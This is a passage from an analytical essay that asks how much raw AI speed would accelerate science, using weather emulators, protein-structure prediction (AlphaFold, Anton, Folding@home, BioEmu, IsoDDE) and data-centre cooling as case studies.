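AI weather emulators seem able to forecast record-breaking weather, at least days to two weeks ahead. Records should be their hardest case, since their training data contain nothing so extreme at that place. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models forecast records better, but *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) traces much of this result to the scoring. An emulator that makes one forecast usually learns to predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, so it rarely predicts a record. A physics-based model predicts records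 much more often, so it scores better if the test counts only days when a record fell, and worse if the test penalises false alarms heavily. Emulators that produce ensembles avoid the averaging. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that these emulators clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat over land, in every region and at every range they tested. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar success for most of the variables it examines.

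### Speedups that depend on a weak rival

AIFS is compared with one of the best physics-based models in the world, and weather stations provide an independent check on both. Emulators in other fields often face easier tests. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related systems and that compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. In 60 of the 76 (79%), they judged that the standard method was a weak baseline, meaning that it was slower than it needed to be.

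McGreivy and Hakim say that in a fair comparison, the two methods should be equally accurate or take equally long, and the standard method should be efficient for the problem. Accuracy matters because a program runs much faster on a coarser grid. Suppose an emulator is trained on data from a physics program run on a very fine grid. The emulator is 256 times faster than the program, but only as accurate as the program would be on a grid four times coarser. In three dimensions, the coarser grid would also make the program 4^4 = 256 times faster, so the emulator has no speed advantage at equal accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim point out that if accuracy is ignored, a method could appear to be orders of magnitude faster than itself.

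They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, and the standard method was faster in seven. One reported speedup shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold, and a solver reported as 12 times faster turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower. In nine of the ten cases, the stronger standard method was at least 100 times faster than the one used in the original article. These results count against many claims for emulators, but they also show that an expert choice of method can speed up a simulation a hundredfold without a new chip. A general AI that knew the whole literature on numerical methods could find many such gains, and they would come more from its choice of methods than from its speed of thought.

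Researchers also tend to publish the comparisons that favour them. McGreivy and Hakim found that only 8% of the abstracts of 60 articles on a machine-learning technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods mentioned speed or the amount of computing needed relative to those methods, compared with 80% for the 76 articles that claimed a win. They call this evidence of bias but not proof. Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate, so the 79% does not apply to AIFS. They also found 14 wins against strong baselines, though these tended to be smaller.

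Even a fair speed comparison can leave out the computing time needed to make the emulator. Suppose training one takes 1,000 simulations and no other computing time, and it then runs 1,000 times faster than the simulation. A project that needs 500 runs would use less computing time without it. For 2,000 runs, making and using the emulator takes as long as 1,002 simulations, a saving of only about half. For a million runs, it takes as long as 2,000 simulations, a 500-fold saving. Emulators therefore suit weather services, which run the same model every few hours for years, far better than an engineer who needs a few dozen simulations of one unusual design.

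### Chaos and the starting state

A forecast also depends on how well people have measured the atmosphere at the start. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two almost identical states develop into completely different weather. If an error doubles every d days, a starting error e grows to the size E, at which the forecast is useless, after

t = d · log₂(E/e) days

A faster computer changes none of these quantities. It delivers the same forecast earlier, but the forecast becomes useless on the same date. Better measurements help, but halving the starting error extends the useful forecast by only one doubling time. In 1966, Jule Charney and colleagues found a doubling time of five days in an early global simulation and concluded that forecasts could not reach much beyond two weeks.

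The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for such a limit in 1969. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger scales. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes seven days to spoil the largest weather patterns, half as long to spread through patterns half the size, and half as long again at each smaller size. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ..., which never exceeds 14 days however small the original error was. Better measurements therefore cannot extend the forecast past a fixed limit, although they could under the simple formula. Researchers reserve the name "real butterfly effect" for this stricter limit.

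Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, summarise later estimates. One study found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days. Others put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and beyond 20 within them. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts cancels some of the random error and extends the range to about 23 days. More computing helps here because it allows large ensembles, which emulators can run with little computation.

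Measurements also take time to arrive. Rasp and colleagues note that global analyses appear only every six hours, and collecting and processing the data adds a further delay, so the latest analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. Even an instant forecast would start from data that old. WeatherNext 3 shortens the delay by adding satellite images about an hour old and issuing a new forecast every hour. This helps most with rain and other fast-changing conditions.

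### Hindcasts that reach 33 days

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind emulator, to make hindcasts, which are forecasts of weather that has already happened. They started from the usual estimate of the atmosphere on a date in 2020, ran the emulator forward and compared the result with what happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state contributed to the error and adjusted all of them slightly. After many repetitions, the starting state gave a far more accurate hindcast.

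Across 732 start times, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a set of 61 hindcasts optimised over 32 days, measurable skill lasted until day 33 and practical skill until day 27.5. Practical skill means a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal weather. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in an analysis, so the observations don't rule them out.

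Nobody could have issued these hindcasts as forecasts, because making them required data on the following weeks' weather. Each long optimisation took about four hours on one A100. A much faster computer could do it in seconds, but the weather data would still take a month to collect.

The hindcasts provide less clear evidence about the atmosphere itself. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, which would make those patterns predictable for longer than Lorenz thought. But an optimiser that uses the weather that followed to adjust the starting state can also cancel the emulator's own mistakes. To test this, they ran the adjusted starting states through Pangu-Weather, an emulator from Huawei. The adjustments reduced its error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and made some hindcasts worse. Pangu-Weather could use only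 part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but a good share of the improvement still seems to be specific to GraphCast.

### Emulators without a butterfly effect

Tests with GraphCast may also make Lorenz's limit look weaker than it is. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI weather models lack the real butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, very small differences between two starting states grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In an AI model they grow slowly, at a rate that does not depend on their size. The AI models are still chaotic, but they lack the rapid small-scale growth that produces the limit.

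Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which are too coarse to include small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval had something much like a butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

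Pangu-Weather, a real emulator, showed the same trade-off. It comes in four versions, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from a day to an hour, error growth became more like that of a physics-based model, but the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of that fall may be ordinary accumulated error, since the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps as the daily one and produces fine-scale variation that its training data barely contain. The experiment with the simplified atmosphere is therefore clearer evidence of the trade-off.

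If this explanation is right, emulators forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without following the small motions, whose errors would spread. Using more computing power to add detail could then make an emulator's forecasts worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues regard the missing butterfly effect as an advantage for daily forecasting but a flaw in a model that is supposed to represent how the atmosphere works. The missing effect also weakens any conclusion about the limits of prediction that rests on emulators alone.

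### Fast answers from a wrong model

Even perfect observations would not make up for a model that represents the atmosphere wrongly. Part of a forecast's error is random and differs from one run to another, while the rest, called bias, is the same in every run. For the average of n independent runs,

expected squared error = bias² + variance/n

where the variance measures the random part. A faster computer can raise n and make the second term as small as anyone likes. It doesn't touch the first. If the bias is 10 units and the random part has a variance of 100, one run has an expected squared error of 200, a hundred runs bring it down to 101, and a million runs leave it at just over 100.

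AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones substantially better than the IFS, but it underestimates their strength because its 31 km grid is too coarse for the inner core of a storm. *AIFS-TC* (2026) compared AIFS forecasts with 70 storms from 2025. The average error in wind speed was 28.9 knots (54 km/h). The average error in central pressure was 11.6 millibars and the bias was 10.2, so nearly all the errors went in the same direction. More runs of AIFS would have repeated the mistake. A simple correction cut the wind speed error to 10.8 knots, close to that of the best operational systems.

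Emulators can break rules that the equations of a physics-based model enforce. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from rising warm air than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this by building the limits into the network's last layer, which also improved its rain forecasts. People could find these errors because negative rain is obviously impossible and weather stations measure rainfall every day.

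Climate projections get no such daily correction. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that emulators of the long-term climate usually learn from data averaged over large areas and over hours or days. They cite simple learned models that lacked some of the system's variables and failed to reproduce its response to an outside change. An emulator with that flaw could simulate a thousand years in an afternoon and still mispredict the effect of more carbon dioxide.

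## Protein folding: why learned patterns did more than faster simulation

Weather emulators learned from physics-based models that already forecast well. Protein scientists had no such model to copy, because simulating how a chain folds was too slow for all but the smallest and fastest-folding proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, the first program to predict protein shapes reliably, learned mainly from structures measured in laboratories.

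A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, and biochemists call each link in the chain a residue. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. "The protein folding problem" can mean any of three questions:

- What shape does a given chain end up in?
- How does the chain get there, and how long does it take?
- How does the finished protein move, and what does it bind to?

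Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues (2026) stress in *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* that AlphaFold 2 predicts only the structure a protein folds into. The prediction applies to idealised conditions and leaves out the route, the timing and the errors that produce misfolded proteins in some diseases. Speed matters to a different degree for predicting the final structure than for working out how the protein reaches it.

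### Levinthal's paradox

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) works through the usual version of the argument. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 bonds between neighbours. If each bond can take three positions, the chain has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10^27 years, whereas real proteins fold in seconds or less.

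Even with a million-fold speedup, this search would still take 10^21 years instead of 10^27, which is tens of billions of times the age of the universe. Each extra bond triples the number of shapes, so even a ten-million-fold speedup, Bostrom's ratio, would let a computer search a chain only about 15 bonds longer in the same time.

Zwanzig and colleagues show that a slight preference for the right positions removes the paradox. In their model, each bond is either right or wrong and flips at random between the two. A wrong bond costs some extra energy, U, which makes right bonds less likely to go wrong. The average time until every bond is right is roughly

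time ≈ (1 + K)^N / (N·k), where K = 2·e^(−U/kT)

Here N is the number of bonds and k is the rate at which a right bond goes wrong. The quantity kT (a single symbol, unrelated to k) is the typical energy of the random jostling of molecules at temperature T. The factor of 2 is there because each bond has two wrong positions and one right one. For 100 bonds, if a wrong bond corrects itself a billion times a second, the formula gives these times:

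| Energy penalty for a wrong bond | Average time to fold |
|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10^28 years |
| 1 kT | about 400,000 years |
| 2 kT | about 1 second |
| 3 kT | about 1 microsecond |

The time in the first row is longer than Levinthal's 10^27 years only because the model tries shapes less often. A physically modest penalty of 2 kT shortens the search by a factor of more than 10^36, which no computer will ever match through speed alone. Zwanzig and colleagues borrow a comparison from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A monkey typing at random would need about 10^40 keystrokes to produce a particular 28-character line of *Hamlet*, but only a few thousand if it could not change letters that were already correct.

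The model leaves out nearly everything about real proteins, and its designers did not expect it to directly help explain how proteins fold. But it does show that Levinthal's arithmetic rules out only blind search. Physical forces guide a real chain as it folds. A program that predicts protein shapes also needs guidance, which it can get by calculating those forces or by learning from proteins whose shapes people have already measured.

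### Half a trillion steps in a row

A molecular dynamics program starts with the position of every atom in the protein and the water around it. Using a set of formulas called a force field, it calculates the force on each atom from its chemical bonds, the short-range attraction and repulsion of close neighbours, and electric charges near and far. It then moves every atom slightly, according to the laws of motion, and repeats the calculation from the new positions.

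The steps have to be tiny because atoms vibrate so fast. They usually last about a femtosecond, which is 10^−15 seconds. Holding the bond lengths fixed allows steps of two femtoseconds, as in the simulations in *p38α Mitogen-Activated Protein Kinase Is a Druggable Target in Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*. One millisecond of a protein's life then takes

10^−3 / (2 × 10^−15) = 5 × 10^11 steps

and each step needs the positions from the one before. Shaw, Dror and colleagues, in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, explain that this makes a long simulation harder than a large one. A larger molecule gives extra processors more atoms to work on, while a longer simulation only adds serial steps.

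D. E. Shaw Research built Anton, a supercomputer that runs only molecular dynamics simulations. One core of an ordinary 2009 processor took 88.5 milliseconds to simulate a single step for a standard test protein, so half a trillion steps would have taken 1,400 years. Anton needed about 15 microseconds per step. The gain came from circuits hard-wired to calculate forces between pairs of atoms, and from links that carried a message between chips in tens of nanoseconds, where ordinary clusters took microseconds. Faster switching did not contribute, since most of each Anton chip ran at 485 MHz, less than a fifth of the ordinary processor's clock rate.

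Amdahl's law shaped Anton's design. In standard software, the calculation best suited to Anton's special circuits took up 64% of the running time, so speeding up that calculation alone could have made the whole simulation at most 2.8 times faster. Shaw and colleagues rearranged the mathematics until the circuits could handle 96% of the work. The main change would have nearly doubled the running time on an ordinary processor, but it more than halved the running time on Anton.

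The first Anton simulated just over a millisecond of the motion of a small protein called BPTI. The previous record for any protein was 10 microseconds. The first molecular dynamics simulation of BPTI, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds, according to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside*. Simulations therefore became more than 100 million times longer in about three decades.

*How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) reports simulations of 12 proteins between 10 and 80 residues long. Eleven folded by themselves into the shapes found in experiments. The twelfth was unstable, but a close relative folded correctly. In about 8 milliseconds of simulated time, the proteins folded or unfolded more than 400 times. Most followed one main route, in which a few key contacts formed early and the parts of the structure appeared in much the same order each time. The simulations gave an answer to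 how a chain reaches its shape, which experiments had struggled to provide for even a single protein.

Those 12 proteins fold unusually fast. The table shows how long a simulation takes on three kinds of machine. The first row uses Shaw and colleagues' estimate that Anton was roughly 100 times faster than the best general-purpose systems, and the last uses the speed that *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) gives for a million-atom system.

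| Machine | Simulated time per day | Time to simulate 1 millisecond | Time to simulate 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose supercomputer, 2009 | about 0.15 microseconds | 18 years | 18,000 years |
| Anton, 2009 | 15 microseconds | 67 days | 180 years |
| Anton 3, 2021 | 100 microseconds | 10 days | 27 years |

More speed is valuable here, although the same speedup made no practical difference to Levinthal's search. A machine a million times faster than Anton 3 could simulate a full second in about 14 minutes. But Anton 3 already completes a two-femtosecond step in about 1.7 microseconds. The faster machine would have to complete each step in 1.7 picoseconds. Light travels only half a millimetre in that time, so separate chips could not exchange their results within a single step.

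Errors in the force field also carry over into the simulation. Shaw and colleagues did not know how accurate the standard force fields would be over a millisecond, because nobody had been able to simulate that long a period. In the 2011 simulations, the proteins furthest from their measured shapes were all bundles of three helices, which suggests a small fault in the force field. Different force fields can also give very different results for the same protein.

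### Folding@home

Unlike Anton, Folding@home used huge numbers of ordinary computers. Its founders launched it in October 2000 as a screen saver that ran simulations on volunteers' machines. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that more than 40,000 people contributed 10,000 years of processor time in about 12 months.

The machines could not share out the steps of one long simulation, so each ran a short simulation of its own. This works because an unfolded chain may wander for microseconds and then fold quite suddenly, so most of the folding time is waiting. If a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, a run of 20 nanoseconds has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of catching it fold, and 10,000 such runs should catch about 20 folding events. The runs add up to 200 microseconds of simulation, but they can all happen at once. Each run must still be long enough for the sudden folding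 step to finish.

Snow, Nguyen and colleagues (2002) simulated the folding of a tiny designed protein called BBA5 in tens of thousands of runs lasting 5 to 20 nanoseconds each. The folding behaviour they predicted agreed very well with laboratory measurements. The longest single folding simulation at the time covered one microsecond.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). At its peak it performed about 10^18 operations a second, five times as many as the fastest conventional supercomputer. It produced a total of a tenth of a second of simulation, spread over dozens of proteins.

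The simulations showed the virus's spike protein opening much wider than in any measured structure, which explained how antibodies could attach to parts of the spike that had looked buried. The team also found more than 50 "cryptic" pockets, hollows that appear only when a protein moves and that a drug might fit into. These results required a way to choose which simulations to run, as well as raw computing power. After each batch of runs, a program mapped the shapes found so far and started the next batch from the most promising ones. Zimmerman and colleagues say this method often captures a movement with orders of magnitude less simulation. Like the energy penalty in Zwanzig's model, it saves time by narrowing the search.

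### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

Evolution is the other source of guidance. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes even where their sequences differ. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one may do less harm when the other changes to fit. Two positions that often change together across many related sequences are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

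Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a network that learned to use such patterns. John Jumper knew the physics-based approach well. He had worked at D. E. Shaw Research and was a co-author when Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010), in *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, simulated proteins folding. AlphaFold 2 works as follows:

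1. The program searches databases of more than two billion protein sequences for relatives of the target and lines them up position by position. It also looks for measured structures of similar proteins, in case there are any.
2. It sets up two tables. One holds the aligned sequences. The other, called the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues and gradually fills with information about where the two sit relative to each other.
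3. A stack of 48 network blocks updates both tables, passing information back and forth between them. The blocks also compare residues in threes, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)
4. The structure module turns the tables into positions in space. It treats each residue as a loose rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly shifts and turns them into place. It also sets the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone.
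5. The program feeds the result back in and runs the network again. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling. With four passes, the information goes through 192 blocks in sequence.
6. Finally, the network estimates how accurate each part of its structure is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 mean very high confidence and scores below 50 very low.

AlphaFold 2 processes a protein through 192 blocks in sequence, which is a lot for a neural network but far fewer than the 5 × 10^11 steps in a simulation of a millisecond of molecular motion. It needs so few because it doesn't simulate the atoms' movements. Its intermediate structures are successive estimates of the final shape, and the protein chain is often broken while the network rearranges the pieces. It found the right shape for one easy protein within the first few blocks, but needed nearly all of them for a difficult protein of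 only 106 residues from the COVID-19 virus.

AlphaFold 2 was tested in 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Across 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as units), its typical error in the position of the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The contest's website adds up each team's results into a single score, which *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

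AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that had no close match in its training data and whose structures were released after those data ended. The median error was 1.46 ångströms. The network therefore can't have simply copied known structures for most of these proteins, though it may have reused familiar fragments.

### Fast predictions from slow measurements

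AlphaFold 2's network takes about a minute to predict the structure of a 384-residue protein on a single chip from 2017, and about two hours for a protein of 2,500 residues. These times exclude the database search. Finding one structure in the laboratory takes months to years. If the laboratory takes a year and the program takes a minute, the program is about 500,000 times faster.

Learned patterns let AlphaFold predict structures for far more proteins than laboratories could have measured. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that, after decades of work, measured structures covered 17% of the residues in human proteins. AlphaFold has since produced more than 200 million predictions. At one minute each, a single chip would need 380 years, but a thousand chips would finish in under five months because each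 protein can be processed separately. Biologists can look up the results without running the model. The predictions also speed up laboratory work by helping researchers interpret X-ray and electron-microscope data.

The accuracy of AlphaFold's predictions depends on the laboratory data it learned from, not on its speed. DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories have been filling since 1971. By 2021 they had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. Even if each had taken only three months, that would be 25,000 years of work. Training the network took about 11 days. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, likewise describes AlphaFold as built on decades of laboratory work and the gradual development of statistical methods.

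Sequence data mattered as well. Accuracy drops substantially when the program finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. Removing two databases made up largely of genetic material from soil, seawater and other environments lowered the average score on the contest's accuracy measure by 6.1 points out of 100. For a few proteins, the score fell by more than 20 points.

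The network also learned from its own predictions. Jumper and colleagues used an early version to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new version on these and measured structures. This improved accuracy considerably. But the early version had learned from the Protein Data Bank, so the extra training examples still depended on measurements.

Fast hardware was still necessary, since 11 days of training would have taken 30 years on computers a thousand times slower. But AlphaFold 2 outperformed its rivals largely because of its design, as they could use the same public structures and several used the same large sequence database. DeepMind also had plenty of computing power, though the final training run used only 128 cores of processors designed for AI.

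DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold in the 2018 contest and a redesigned version in 2020. If a fast AI had done those two years of design instantly, the whole effort would have been about 4% shorter, because the training data would still have required the 47 years of measurements up to its 2018 cut-off. A cleverer method might have needed fewer structures and so succeeded years earlier, although nobody knows how few would have been enough. Faster thinking alone would not guarantee finding such a method.

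Premise 4 is at best half true for structure prediction. Computing speed limited progress while researchers tried to calculate structures from physics, but once they turned to learning, they needed measured structures and a good way to learn from them.

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold 2 has learned any physics. Agarwal and McShan describe two camps in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*. One holds that the network only recognises patterns from known structures and related sequences, since it never calculates an energy. The other suspects that it has indirectly learned something like an energy function. This matters in practice because a program that has learned only patterns is more likely to fail on proteins unlike those it was trained on.

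### BioEmu and the range of shapes

The third question, how finished proteins move, is closer to what molecular dynamics was designed for. A protein in water keeps changing shape, and what it does often depends on how much time it spends in each one. Researchers express this as a difference in free energy:

ΔG = −kT · ln(p_A / p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the shares of time that the protein spends in shapes A and B. At room temperature kT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), so an error of 1 kcal/mol makes the ratio of the two shares wrong by a factor of about five.

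In *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (2025), Lewis, Hempel and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced BioEmu, a learned emulator that generates a protein's range of shapes directly. BioEmu uses part of AlphaFold 2 to process the protein's sequence, then a diffusion model refines random positions into a structure in 30 to 50 steps. Each run gives one shape, and thousands of runs show how common each shape is.

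BioEmu's training had three stages. It first learned from AlphaFold's database of predicted structures, arranged to encourage a variety of shapes for each sequence. It then learned from more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics on thousands of proteins. One Anton 3 machine would take five and a half years to simulate that much. Finally, the team adjusted BioEmu to match more than 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability. These measurements come without structures, so the team compared each one with the share of BioEmu's samples that were folded.

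Lewis and colleagues tested how far a learned model could replace simulation, using the 12 small proteins that Anton had folded in 2011. They trained the model on 11 proteins at a time and tested it on the twelfth. Its free energies differed from Anton's by 0.74 kcal/mol on average, roughly as much as two standard force fields differ from each other. The simulations had taken between 2,000 and more than 100,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip. The model took between a minute and an hour to draw 10,000 samples, a speedup of ten thousand to a hundred thousand times.

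The main version of BioEmu had an error of about 0.9 kcal/mol against simulations and slightly less against laboratory measurements of stability. Lewis and colleagues also tested whether it could find protein shapes already known from experiments. They counted it as a success if at least one sample in a thousand came close enough to the measured structure.

| Type of change | Share of known shapes found |
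|---|---|
| Large movements of whole domains | 83% |
| Part of the chain unfolds: folded shape | 70% |
| Part of the chain unfolds: unfolded shape | 81% |
| Hidden pocket: open, with a molecule bound | 86% |
| Hidden pocket: nothing bound | 56% |

The gap between the last two rows probably comes from the training data. Laboratories often solve a protein's structure many times with different molecules bound to it and only once or twice without, so BioEmu may have learned to favour the bound shape. More simulation of the same kind would not necessarily correct this. But BioEmu's errors did fall as Lewis and colleagues added simulations of more proteins, so fast simulation is still useful as a source of training data.

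BioEmu handles only single protein chains at one temperature, about 27°C. It does not represent cell membranes or small molecules such as drugs, and it gives no confidence score. It also does not predict how quickly a protein changes shape. It can estimate that a pocket is open 5% of the time, but not whether the pocket opens every microsecond or every second. Molecular dynamics can estimate such timings, and Lewis and colleagues suggest starting simulations from the shapes that BioEmu generates.

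Nobody has built an equivalent of AlphaFold that predicts folding routes. Griffié and colleagues think a lack of data is a large part of the reason, because researchers have no shared archive of these routes comparable to the Protein Data Bank. Single-molecule experiments are only now making it feasible to collect such data systematically. Folding inside a cell is even harder to predict, because helper proteins called chaperones intervene and the chain can start folding while the cell is still making it.

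### Binding, AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE

Drug designers mostly want to know what a protein binds to. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Its accuracy falls for combinations unlike those in its training data, which is a serious drawback in a search for new drugs.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched, announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). On the hardest part of a test called Runs N' Poses, in which the proteins and small molecules are least like anything in the training data, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. In a test on 334 antibodies attached to their targets, it produced high-quality structures 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, another AI model. The earlier models were therefore weak on the antibody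 test, because no success rate can exceed 100%, which limits AlphaFold 3's to about 43% and Boltz-2's to about 5%.

IsoDDE also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. It beat all other deep-learning methods on three public benchmarks and can be more accurate than physics-based calculations, which take far longer and require a measured crystal structure. This is the clearest case in the field of a learned model beating simulation on both speed and accuracy.

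IsoDDE can also find binding sites. For about 15 years, researchers knew of one main place to attach a drug to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark damaged proteins for destruction. Early in 2026, a laboratory discovered a second, hidden pocket. Given only cereblon's sequence, IsoDDE located both. It makes such predictions in seconds, while the usual laboratory method, soaking crystals in many small molecules, is slow and expensive. The laboratory found the second pocket before IsoDDE did, so the result shows what IsoDDE could do for a less familiar protein.

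Isomorphic Labs uses IsoDDE every day in its own projects, but the system is proprietary, so other researchers cannot run it as they can AlphaFold. Even if a prediction of binding is correct, the molecule still has to go through clinical trials before it can become a medicine.

### What remains unsolved

Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the team that developed AlphaFold. John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP, was not surprised. In 2020 he had said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, and he thinks DeepMind chose the problem because success would be easy to recognise. He said other problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet", including how proteins work within larger molecular machines, which shapes they switch between and how other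 molecules bind to them. His view is a fair summary of the evidence. AlphaFold has succeeded, but mainly at predicting structures.

Chemistry World describes a test of AlphaFold on fold-switching proteins, which have more than one stable structure. Lauren Porter's team at the US National Institutes of Health used several versions of AlphaFold to generate more than 500,000 structures for 99 of these proteins, and counted a success when both known shapes appeared. AlphaFold succeeded for 32 of the 92 proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of the seven that probably were not, and the training data included a relative of that one. Seven proteins are a small sample, but the results suggest that AlphaFold often reproduces memorised second shapes rather than deriving them.

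The test averaged about 5,000 structures per protein, so a lack of attempts can hardly explain the failures. More attempts do help with antibodies. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* notes that when AlphaFold 3 makes many predictions of an antibody and its target, the one it ranks highest keeps improving, even at 1,000 random starting points. Faster hardware helps directly with problems like this, where the model sometimes produces the right answer and its confidence score is good enough to pick it out.

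AlphaFold 3 can also predict the wrong shape for the conditions. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is attached to it and closes around certain drugs, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. BioEmu is similarly biased towards bound shapes.

Some proteins, or long stretches of them, have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually shows these disordered regions as loose ribbons with very low confidence scores. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a helix that isn't there, but nearly always gives it a very low score, so a careful user can spot the error. High scores can also be unreliable. Agarwal and McShan show a partly disordered plant protein whose measured structure differed from AlphaFold 2's high-confidence prediction. They also cite a study of 588 peptides (very short chains) in which the structure with the best score was often not the most accurate.

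Unfamiliar molecules are difficult for a related reason. "Orphan" proteins have no known relatives, so the program has few evolutionary patterns to work with. Membrane proteins make up less than 3% of the measured structures, although AlphaFold 2 predicts many of them well. DeepMind did not train AlphaFold 2 to predict the effects of mutations, which doctors would like to know. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 gives small molecules the wrong mirror-image form 4.4% of the time, and the two forms of a drug can act quite differently in the body.

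One promising remedy is to give the program new measurements. About 85% of the structures in the Protein Data Bank come from crystals, which hold a protein still and often leave its most flexible parts invisible. ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes a method that steers AlphaFold 3 towards sets of shapes that agree with laboratory data on the protein. AlphaFold 3 alone gave essentially one shape for ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, but it gave a wider range when guided by data from nuclear magnetic resonance, which can measure proteins in solution. Electron-microscope data also corrected its prediction for a fibre of amyloid-beta, the protein that forms clumps in Alzheimer's disease, where AlphaFold 3 alone had paired the molecules completely wrongly.

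The method cannot give an answer until someone has made the measurement. Many measurements already exist, though, and crystal data in the Protein Data Bank contain traces of movement that earlier analyses ignored. Alex Bronstein, who led the work, thinks his team could reprocess all the structures in the bank within a couple of years. The team plans to retrain the program on the results.

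## Data centres: cooling, scheduling and faster code

AlphaFold depended on laboratory measurements that took decades to collect, but a data centre records its own temperatures, workloads and running times as it operates. An AI system's speed helps more with some data-centre tasks than with others. Cooling equipment takes minutes to respond to a new setting, scheduling software places many jobs on machines every second, and engineers can spend months making one important program faster.

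### How DeepMind's cooling system works

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Pumped water carries the heat to cooling towers, which release it outdoors, mostly by evaporation. When the outside air is too warm or humid for that, refrigeration machines called chillers take over. Operators choose water temperatures, pump speeds and the number of chillers to run, and each choice affects the others.

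The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole data centre / energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.12 means that for every unit of energy the computers use, cooling, power conversion and other overhead use another 0.12.

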